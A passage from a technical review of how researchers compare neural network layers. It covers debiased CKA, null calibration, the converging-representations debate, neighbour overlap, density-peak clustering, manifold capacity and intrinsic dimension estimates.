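The inflation comes from the self-comparisons on the diagonals of the tables K and L. In a wide random layer they are far larger than the other entries, so any two such tables look alike. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If K° and L° are the tables without their diagonals, and kᵢ and lᵢ are their row sums, it computes

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ K°ᵢⱼL°ᵢⱼ − 2Σᵢkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2) + (Σᵢkᵢ)(Σᵢlᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

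debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

This version averages exactly zero over shuffles. It can be negative, and for the four words it is −0.32. Shi and colleagues' result for its spread implies that, with 1,000 inputs, chance typically moves it by only 0.0014. A debiased score of 0.02 can therefore be clear evidence of a very weak relation.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the correction by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with others of 10 to 250,000 units. Biased CKA rose with width, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. For unequal widths, the chance score of biased CKA is √(d₁/(n + d₁) · d₂/(n + d₂)), which rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

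They then compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. Biased CKA rose from layer to layer even when they shuffled the recordings, so the rise alone was not evidence of an effect of depth. With debiased CKA, the shuffled data scored zero, the functional MRI data kept a small positive score, and the magnetoencephalography data showed no agreement.

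The usual correction has a bias of its own when the researcher records only some of the units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the expected score is then roughly

true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where Q is the number of recorded units and γ is the participation ratio with unlimited inputs. If two populations of neurons agree perfectly, each has a participation ratio of 300, and the researcher records 200 units from each, the corrected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Their own estimator also leaves out the products in which a unit meets itself, just as debiased CKA leaves out those in which an input meets itself. In their simulations it recovered the true value even from small samples of units.

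This second correction matters mainly for brain recordings, because a researcher can normally record every unit in a frozen network. It also matters for a network when someone keeps only a random subset of the units in a very wide convolutional layer to save memory.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers often score every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deeper networks can look more alike because they have more pairs to compare. Gröger and colleagues call this the depth confounder. They prove that the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. This effect grows slowly with M, but it adds to the inflation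 from width.

Their remedy, null calibration, works with any similarity measure. With 200 shuffles and a 5 per cent error rate, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose the summary to report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, and compute it. Call the result s.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, using the same new order in all its layers. Recompute the whole summary, including the search for the highest pair.
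3. Do this 200 times, which gives 200 values that could arise without any relation between the networks.
4. Add s to these values, sort all 201 from lowest to highest, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. (The position is 0.95 × 201, rounded up.)
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

If the networks are unrelated, s exceeds τ at most 5 per cent of the time. The rescaling also corrects the inflated score in the earlier example, where the true CKA was 0.25, the measured score was 0.85 and the chance level was 0.80. The rescaled score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

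Step 2 has to repeat the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated networks with 2 to 128 layers. When they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then searched for the highest score, that score still grew with depth. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the growth. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if several sentences come from the same document, the researcher has to shuffle whole documents or shuffle sentences only within each document.

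Within a single network, the test for any relation at all is too easy, because neighbouring layers share a residual stream and will pass the test regardless of what they represent. The calibrated scores are still useful there because they make zero mean the same thing in every cell of a heatmap.

### The dispute over converging models

Calibration changed the evidence in a prominent debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures and reported the best-matching layers.

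Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced linear CKA's correlation with the capability ranking of the language models from 0.86 to 0.45, and Procrustes similarity's from 0.89 to 0.39. Neighbour overlap, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two layers have in common, kept its correlation of about 0.85. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, here about 0.01, however wide the layers are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

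Both parts of that conclusion have since met objections. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures aren't very local. In such a small set, the picture nearest to a car may show any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if the number of neighbours, k, grew with the set, at one per cent of its size. They interpret this to mean that the models agree on broad categories but not on detail. They suspect that the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap.

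Shi and colleagues question the other half of the finding, that global agreement disappears. Each pair of layers has its own chance level for CKA, and the threshold for the maximum score tends to follow the highest chance level, even when a different pair has the best score. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. Calibration subtracts the threshold from the score and divides the result by one minus the threshold. Calibrating the first pair alone gives 0.44, but calibrating the maximum uses a threshold of about 0.40 and gives 0.17. If larger models contain more layers with high chance levels, calibrating the maximum can erase a real trend.

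The table shows, for four families of language models, the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

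With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. Calibration changed the debiased CKA trends by at most 0.06.

That reopens the question but doesn't settle it in favour of Huh and colleagues. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The result also depends on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With that preparation, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, both after subtracting the chance level. With scaling alone, the two trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Because a routine preprocessing step can reverse the trend under either measure, the claim of convergence needs much better support than it has so far.

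### A few inputs can decide the score

CKA weights directions by their variance, and a single distant point can supply most of the variance. Suppose we record 1,000 inputs in a random layer 50 units wide, copy the layer, and move one input in the copy very far away. The other 999 inputs keep exactly the same arrangement, but CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 towards 0.007. Conversely, if the same input lies very far from the rest in two otherwise unrelated layers, their CKA approaches 1.

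According to Murphy and colleagues' summary, Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that moving a subset of the points changes CKA strongly, and that someone who sets out to do so can push the score almost anywhere without changing how the network behaves. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports an experiment inspired by theirs, on 1,000 synthetic points and on 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer. As 2 per cent of the points were perturbed more and more strongly and the rest stayed fixed, CKA eventually dropped to nearly zero. A neighbour-based score also dropped, which is surprising because 2 per cent of the points should appear in few of the other points' neighbour lists. The paper's proposed alternative compares only the order of distances, so its error depends on how many points are outliers and not on how far away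 they are.

Extreme inputs also explain a well-known pattern in similarity heatmaps. In 2021 Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that the heatmaps of very wide or deep image networks often have a large bright block of similar layers. The block appeared when the network was large relative to its training data. Its layers shared one dominant principal component, and the block faded when the researchers removed that component. These layers could naturally be interpreted as surplus, like those in the lengthened network of Kornblith and colleagues.

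But the dominant component differed between networks trained from different random weights, which would be odd if it reflected something basic about the task. In 2022 the same researchers traced it to a small group of images with very large activations. Each training run had its own group, whose images shared a simple feature such as background colour. A bright block may therefore show only that many layers place the same few images far from all the others. Redrawing the heatmap without the inputs that have the largest activations is a useful check.

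### Testing the measures themselves

A similarity measure has no obvious right answer to check against. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in 2021 that a good measure should respond to changes in a representation that affect what a classifier can do with it, and ignore other changes. They varied the random starting weights of networks, altered representations by hand, and compared the similarity scores with the accuracy of probes trained on the resulting representations. Of the three measures they tested, Procrustes distance did well overall, although CKA was more popular.

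The four-word example shows that CKA can be misleadingly high or misleadingly low. If one deletes the first column of layer A, no classifier can use the layer to tell animals from vehicles, but its CKA with the original is still 0.99 because spelling accounts for most of the variance. CKA between layers A and B is only 0.22, although a linear classifier can do equally well with either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives the general formula for CKA in this kind of mismatch, 2M/(M² + 1), where M sets how unequally each layer weights the two distinctions. The formula gives 0.22 when M = 9 and approaches zero as M grows.

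Strong noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to a copy of a k-dimensional representation reduces the CKA between the original and the copy to the order of √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) presents the broadest benchmark so far, covering 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items). Its six tests are based on different ideas of what similarity should mean. Khandait and Gerken used this benchmark for their combined-layer scores.

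| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Give lower similarity to models whose accuracy differs more |
| Outputs | Give lower similarity to models whose individual predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Separate models by the share of random labels in their training data |
| Shortcuts | Separate models by how far they could rely on an artificial cue that reveals the label |
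| Augmentation | Separate models by how heavily their training data had been altered |
| Layer order | Give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in one network |

The accuracy and output tests use the models' behavior as the standard. The other four tests use groups that the researchers set up, so they rely on assumptions, for example that a model trained with a shortcut actually uses it.

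No measure did best in all three domains. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbour overlap that few researchers had used for this purpose, did best on images. Even small differences in how a measure was defined could change the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at separating BERT models by their share of random labels.

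The layer-order test is the most relevant here because it is the only one that compares layers within a network. The entries below are rank correlations with the distance between layers, for one model of each kind, with signs set so that 1 is perfect.

| Measure | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (text) | ResNet18 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
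| Procrustes, scaled | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

RSA and linear CKA are the safest choices on this evidence. PWCCA orders the layers of BERT perfectly but barely orders those of ResNet18, so success on one kind of network doesn't reliably predict success on another. The test also assumes that similarity falls steadily with distance. If a network's late layers returned to an arrangement from its early ones, a measure that correctly detected this would score lower for it. Because the other five tests use only the last hidden layer, a high overall rank doesn't show that a measure works well in the middle of a network.

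### What a layer comparison should report

Readers can judge a layer comparison only if it is reported in enough detail to rule out these problems. The following checks take little extra work once the activations are saved.

- **Size and stability.** State the number of inputs and the width of each layer, and recompute the scores on random subsets of the inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth still varied slightly more with 30,000.
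- **Chance level.** Say whether CKA is biased or debiased, and show the average score after shuffling for every pair of layers, not just one average for the whole heatmap.
- **Choice of layers.** Say whether the layers were fixed in advance. If the study searched for the best pair, calibrate the whole search and give the result at a few fixed depths as well.
- **Extreme inputs.** Give the share of variance in the first principal component of each layer, and repeat the heatmap without the one or two per cent of inputs that have the largest activations.
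- **Preparation.** Describe any clipping or rescaling of the activations, and test whether the main result survives without it.
- **A second measure.** Add one that ignores different things, such as neighbour overlap next to CKA, and give both k and n for it.
- **Other training runs.** Repeat the comparison on networks that started from different random weights, if any exist. For large language models there is often only one, and the result then describes that model alone.

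## Neighbours, clusters and class separation

CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, but semantic structure is often more local. If a layer groups pictures by what they show, the nearest neighbours of a cat picture in that layer should be other cat pictures, whatever the overall shape of the layer's representation.

### Counting shared neighbours

For each input i, list the k inputs closest to it in layer l, usually by Euclidean distance, and call this list Sₗ(i). Neighbourhood overlap is the average share of the list that two layers l and m have in common:

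overlap(l, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Sₗ(i) ∩ Sₘ(i)| / k

where N is the number of inputs and the vertical bars count the members of a set. To compare a layer with labels, one replaces the second list with Y(i), the set of all other inputs that carry i's label:

overlap(l, labels) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Sₗ(i) ∩ Y(i)| / k

In the four-word example, every word has a different nearest neighbour in layer A than in layer B. With k = 1, the overlap between the two layers is therefore 0, while the overlap with the labels "animal" and "vehicle" rises from 0 in A to 1 in B. With k = 2, each word has the same two neighbours in both layers, so the overlap between the layers is 1. One of those two neighbours shares the word's label, so the overlap with the labels is also the same in both layers, and neither score shows the shift from spelling to meaning.

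Each word in the example shares its category with only one other word, so at k = 2 the label overlap could not exceed 0.5 in any layer. A researcher should therefore keep k well below the number of inputs per class.

The first formula also works for layers of two different models if both process the same inputs or matched ones, such as pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues used it this way and called it mutual nearest neighbours. This is the kind of agreement that remained after calibration in the dispute over whether models converge. Here "mutual" means that an input is on both models' lists, whereas elsewhere it often means that two points in a single cloud are on each other's lists. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists combined, so a share of 0.5 becomes 0.33.

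### Where neighbourhoods change in image networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, applied both scores to ResNet152, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They used 300 categories with 300 images each and set k to 30, a tenth of the images in a category. If neighbours were chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of an image's neighbours would share its category.

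At layer 142 the label overlap was still only 0.10, and the neighbour lists shared almost nothing with those of the output layer. By layer 151 the label overlap had reached 0.72. The neighbour overlap with the output layer rose to 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152.

Neighbours changed before layer 142 too, but slowly. After a large reshuffle in the first layer, consecutive layers shared about 95 per cent of their neighbours, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of a neighbour list. At layer 142 the overlap between consecutive layers fell to 0.55 in one step. It dropped again near layer 151. The paper reports an overlap of 0.61 there, but *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis completed in 2022 that extends these experiments, reports 0.31.

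Ten other convolutional networks showed the same late rise, and Doimo reports that it tended to be later and sharper in deeper networks. However, the average at layer 151 combines two quite different groups of images, one with almost only neighbours of their own category and the other with almost none.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, Doimo found that the same network's linear CKA with the output layer rose steadily from the early layers on. RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth rose late, as the overlap did, and narrower bandwidths made the rise sharper. According to both works, linear CKA rises earlier because the middle layers already separate broad groups, whereas the overlap rises only once the nearest images match.

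The layer at which the overlap begins to rise also depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 78 per cent of neighbours share a digit even in the raw pixels. When Doimo shrank the digits and moved them to random places, that figure fell to 17 per cent, and the overlap began to rise around layer 34, as it also did for CIFAR-10. The sudden change at layer 142 is therefore a result for ImageNet in this network, not a general property of networks with 150 layers.

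A few inputs can also fill much of the other inputs' neighbour lists. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Most of these "hubs" looked like dots or blobs on plain backgrounds. If two layers have the same hubs, their neighbour lists share entries even if the lists have nothing else in common. Shuffling the inputs doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the match between the hubs. Counting how often each input appears on other inputs' lists helps identify hubs.

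### Finding clusters without labels

Neighbour lists show whether nearby inputs share a label, but not whether the cloud of points splits into separate groups. Density-peak clustering looks for crowded regions separated by sparser ones, and it doesn't need labels or a preset number of clusters. Doimo and colleagues used it roughly as follows.

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent directions in which the cloud varies locally.
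2. Estimate the density at each point as ρᵢ = k/(N·Vᵢ). Vᵢ is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that reaches from point i to its k-th neighbour.
3. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than all its k neighbours and is not among the k neighbours of any denser point.
4. Put every other point in the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density. Following these links from any point leads uphill to a peak.
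5. Find the border between each pair of touching clusters and take its densest point, called the saddle because it resembles a mountain pass.
6. Merge a peak with the neighbouring one if it hardly rises above the saddle, that is, if log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z√((4k + 2)/(k(k + 1))). Repeat until no peak fails the test.

Z sets how strong the evidence for a peak must be. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, for instance, a peak must be about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle to be kept. Joining the clusters with the densest saddles between them first produces a tree that shows how the clusters are related.

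The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares the clusters with labels. It counts the pairs of inputs that clusters and labels both put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance:

ARI = (agreements − expected agreements) / (all pairs − expected agreements)

Suppose each word in the four-word example forms a cluster with its nearest neighbour. In layer A, the clusters agree with the categories on 2 of the 6 pairs, fewer than the 3.33 expected by chance, so the ARI is −0.5. In layer B, they agree on all 6 pairs, so the ARI is 1.

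### Broad categories before fine ones

Clustering ResNet152's layers in this way gives a sequence of quite different landscapes. The details for layer 145 come from the thesis.

| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large peaks, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One peak |
| 97 to 142 | Two large peaks, one mostly animals and one mostly artefacts |
| 145 | Smaller groups, such as dogs, insects or four-wheeled vehicles |
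| 148 | Birds, insects, ships, buildings and some single categories |
| Output | Peaks that mostly correspond to single categories |

The division by brightness disappears early, and divisions by category form later. Between layers 97 and 142, the ARI with the broad animal and artefact labels reaches 0.22, while the ARI with the 300 fine categories stays at 0. After layer 142, the broad ARI falls to 0 and the fine ARI rises to 0.55.

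The broad distinction persists at the output despite that fall in ARI, which penalises a clustering for splitting a category into several clusters. Animal peaks lie mainly on one side and artefact peaks on the other, and the tree of saddles separates mammals from other animals and groups similar breeds of dog together. Doimo also measured the output layer during training. After the first of 90 passes through the data, 90 per cent of an image's neighbours already shared its broad label, compared with about half by chance, but the broad ARI stayed low throughout training.

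The thesis extends the analysis to other designs, including a ViT and Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels. The table gives scores for the 300 fine categories.

| Network | Label overlap at the output | ARI at the output |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| VGG19 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| ResNet152 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| ViT | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Image GPT | 0 | about 0 |

VGG19 scores well on overlap but much worse on ARI because nearly two thirds of its images remain in large clusters that haven't split. In the ViT the change is gradual, and separate peaks already form in the middle of the network. Image GPT's label overlap climbs to 0.35 at layer 20, almost AlexNet's final value, then drops to zero at the end. The output is a poor place to look for categories in a network that wasn't trained to classify. Valeriani and colleagues later found that in such image generators the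 layers with the most semantic content lie between two peaks of intrinsic dimension.

### How much the settings matter

The overlap curves kept their shape over a wide range of k and dataset sizes, but the number of density peaks was less stable. With k fixed at 30, Doimo found four peaks in ResNet152's input. A variant that chooses k separately for each point, with an average k between 3 and 20, gave 49 peaks, most of them containing only a few images. A larger k smooths away small bumps in the density, some of which may be real.

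The estimated dimension matters too. If rᵢ is the distance from point i to its k-th neighbour, the density formula gives

log ρᵢ − log ρⱼ = d · (log rⱼ − log rᵢ)

An estimate of d that is 10 per cent too high therefore exaggerates every difference in log density by 10 per cent. The threshold in step 6 doesn't depend on d, so more peaks will pass it.

Density estimates also become unreliable in high dimensions. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that puts the limit at 15 to 20 dimensions, depending on the data. In ResNet152, the dimension is highest around layer 34, which is also where the algorithm finds a single peak, so the method may be missing finer structure there. The overlap with labels is a useful independent check because it doesn't use d, and it is also close to zero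 at that depth.

### Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning

The 2024 study by Doimo and colleagues applies the method to language models. It compares few-shot prompting with fine-tuning, two common ways to improve a model's performance on a task. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning continues training on such examples. The researchers used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. They recorded the representation of the last token of each prompt in models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and set k = 16. The fine-tuned models' weights were fixed during the analysis but differed from those of the original models.

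The table compares the clusters with two sets of labels: the subject of the question and the letter of the right answer. The subject scores are for the best layer, and the answer scores are typical of the later layers.

| Model | Subject ARI, five examples | Answer ARI, five examples | Answer ARI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.45 |
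| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |

Without examples in the prompt, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. With five examples, more than 80 per cent of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama 3 8B came from one subject, and related subjects such as statistics and machine learning had neighbouring density peaks. The layer with the highest ARI was also closer to the input when the prompt contained more examples.

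Part of this clustering may come from shared text. MMLU's pool of examples has only five per subject, so if the examples came from the question's own subject, as is usual, every five-shot prompt in a subject contained the same five in some order. Prompts that share so much wording could cluster in the first few layers even if those layers represented little about the topic. Using different examples for every question would show how much of the clustering remains.

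The fine-tuned models' answer scores are low, but close to the highest one could expect given their accuracy. The models answered 65, 78.5 and 62 per cent of questions correctly. If they grouped all questions perfectly by the letter they chose, and their errors were spread evenly over the other letters, the ARI between those groups and the correct letters would be only about 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24. Few-shot prompting gave the smaller models similar accuracy without forming clusters by answer letter. A model can pick the right letter if a question's point lies on the correct side of a boundary, even if no gap separates the groups.

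Neighbourhood overlap shows where fine-tuning changed each model. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the overlap between the original and the fine-tuned network fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. In the 70B model, it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33. Fine-tuning thus mostly rearranged the second half of each network, where the answer clusters form.

The findings of such a study depend on the choice of labels. Meaningful clusters seem to appear early and then dissolve if researchers check only the subjects, but seem to appear late if they check only the answers.

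### How many classes a layer can keep apart

Overlap and density peaks both show whether inputs of one class lie close together, but a linear readout requires only a flat boundary between classes. Such a boundary exists in both layers, although label overlap is 0 in layer A and 1 in layer B.

Manifold capacity measures this kind of separation for many classes at once. A class's manifold is the cloud of points that its inputs form in a layer. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) credits Chung and colleagues with the first general solution, which extended a theory of separating single points to whole clouds.

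Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, consider a layer with N units and P class clouds. Assign each cloud at random to one of two sides, and ask whether a hyperplane (a flat boundary) can put every cloud entirely on its own side. When P/N is small this almost always works, and above a critical value it almost always fails. The critical value is the capacity:

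α = P/N at the tipping point, with 2/M ≤ α ≤ 2

Here M is the number of points per cloud. The upper limit applies when each cloud has shrunk to a single point, and the lower limit applies when the clouds are random groups of points. At a capacity of 0.02, for example, separating 50 classes takes about 2,500 units. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes a version that one can simulate directly by finding the smallest number of dimensions in which the clouds remain separable.

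The theory also relates capacity to the shape of the clouds. For each random assignment, at most one "anchor point" per cloud fixes the position of the boundary. A cloud's effective radius is how far its anchor points spread across assignments, relative to the distance between clouds, and its effective dimension is the number of directions in which they spread. Smaller values of either mean higher capacity.

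Cohen and colleagues measured 50 ImageNet classes at a time in AlexNet. From the pixels to the last layer before the output, the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 at the end, though not steadily. Capacity began near the level of random groups and ended about ten times higher, with most of the gain in the last layers. The results for VGG-16 were similar.

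Two controls make this result convincing. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement, so the network's design alone doesn't explain the gain. The trained network showed no improvement when the images were shuffled among classes.

Capacity is harder to estimate when the clouds of different classes are correlated. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) notes that earlier work had ignored these correlations or approximated them coarsely, and derives a formula that includes them. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), which measures capacity in language models, lists weak correlation between the clouds' centres as one of the conditions that raise capacity.

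A layer that spaces its classes evenly can have higher capacity than one that groups them by meaning. This is because the random assignments include meaningless ones, such as cats and buses against dogs and cars, and placing all the animals near one another makes such a split harder.

### Semantic and label structure in the same layer

A theory called neural collapse predicts that after long training, all inputs with the same label end up at one point in the last layer, and the points for different labels are equally far apart. If the labels were "red circle", "red square" and "blue square", for example, red circles would be no closer to red squares than to blue squares.

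Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis tested this in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), using small transformers and artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs described a coloured shape, and the model had to name one of eight combinations of colour and shape. The second language followed a fixed sentence template, and in the third the relevant word depended on a tree-like grammar. In all three, inputs with different labels could share a hidden category.

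Nearest neighbours cannot settle the question here. With 100 inputs per label, the 30 nearest neighbours of a red circle may all be red circles, which says nothing about where the red squares are. The researchers therefore left out pairs with the same label and computed

gap = mean similarity of pairs that share a category − mean similarity of pairs that share none

They also measured how closely each layer matched the pattern of equal spacing, or its counterpart for labels of unequal frequency. In the last layer, semantic structure was strongest early in training and then weakened, while the label pattern grew stronger.

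The later layers generally matched the label pattern best. The gap showed no consistent pattern across layers. In the simplest language, it could remain visible in the early and middle layers after the last layer had become mostly label-driven. In the other two languages, the upper layers often had both a large gap and a strong label pattern.

Late layers can group inputs by label without losing the relations between labels, much as ResNet152's output keeps animals apart from artefacts. The evidence for large language models is still limited. The transformers studied had at most eight layers and were trained on small datasets for 10,000 passes, whereas a large model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

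## Dimension and spread across depth

The density-peak method needed an estimate of the cloud's intrinsic dimension. Researchers also track this dimension across layers, along with matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a layer's variance is spread over its directions. Neither measure depends on labels or on which input is at which point, so layers A and B of the four-word example have the same values for both. A change in either measure shows that the cloud's shape has changed, but not what the change means.

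### Estimating dimension from two distances

TwoNN, the estimator in most of these studies, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. It assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour.

1. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d.
2. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches to the second neighbour. It is therefore closer than r₂/m with probability (1/m)^d.
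3. That is the same as saying that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds m with probability m^(−d).
4. The logarithm of such a ratio averages 1/d, so the estimate is one divided by the average logarithm:

d = N / Σᵢ ln(r₂/r₁)

where N is the number of points. On a line, half of the ratios exceed 2. In ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does, because almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface and the two neighbours are nearly the same distance away.

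In the four-word example, every word has its nearest neighbour at distance 1 and the next at distance 3. The ratio is always 3, so the estimate is 1/ln 3, or about 0.91, for both layers. Adding 10 to both distances lowers the ratio to 13/11 and raises the estimate to about 6, although four points can't span more than three dimensions. Multiplying both distances by 10 leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged. The estimate rises as the ratio approaches 1, meaning that the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

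Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be too low even with large samples. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and a related estimator that uses 20 neighbours both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions, so even nearest neighbours remain far apart in a high-dimensional cloud.

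### Choosing how far to look

Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a strip one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Neighbouring points are about a millimetre apart, so the width hardly affects their distances and TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. With ten million points, neighbours would be closer together than the strip is wide, and the estimate would be about 2. Noise in real data has a similar effect, because it adds directions that are detectable only among the closest neighbours. Using neighbours that are too far away causes different errors, because the cloud may curve or change in density over that distance.

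GRIDE, the generalized ratios estimator, extends TwoNN by comparing the 2k-th neighbour with the k-th. Under the same assumption of constant density, now out to neighbour 2k, the ratio μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ has the probability density

f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant here. At k = 1 this reduces to the TwoNN distribution. For larger k, a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. The researcher repeats this with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and looks for a range over which the estimate stays nearly constant. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, settled on values of k between 16 and 128 for ordinary text. Halving or doubling k barely changed their curves.

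### The rise and fall over depth

In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to convolutional image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks. They estimated the dimension separately for each of seven large ImageNet categories, using 500 images per category. In most of the networks the estimate rose over the early layers and then fell towards the output, where it was between 13 and 24 and correlated with the network's accuracy. The low values at the output are consistent with the clustering results, in which images of the same category draw together in the late layers.

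Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, looked for the same shape in transformers trained without labels. They ran 25,299 protein sequences through ESM-2, which is trained to fill in missing amino acids, and 90,000 ImageNet images through Image GPT, which is trained to predict the next pixel. They averaged over tokens to get one vector per input.

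| Model | Parameters | Dimension at the first peak | Dimension after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 32 | 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT | 76 million | 25 | falls, with no second peak |
| Image GPT | 455 million | 28 | 22, then a lower second peak |
| Image GPT | 1.4 billion | 32 | 22, then a lower second peak |

The first peak falls within roughly the first third of each network. In ESM-2 a long plateau follows, and the dimension rises back towards its input value only in the last layers. Larger models have higher peaks but nearly the same low values. An earlier study that compared protein sequences without a neural network estimated their dimension at between 6 and 12, close to the plateau's value. This makes it less likely that the plateau is peculiar to ESM-2.

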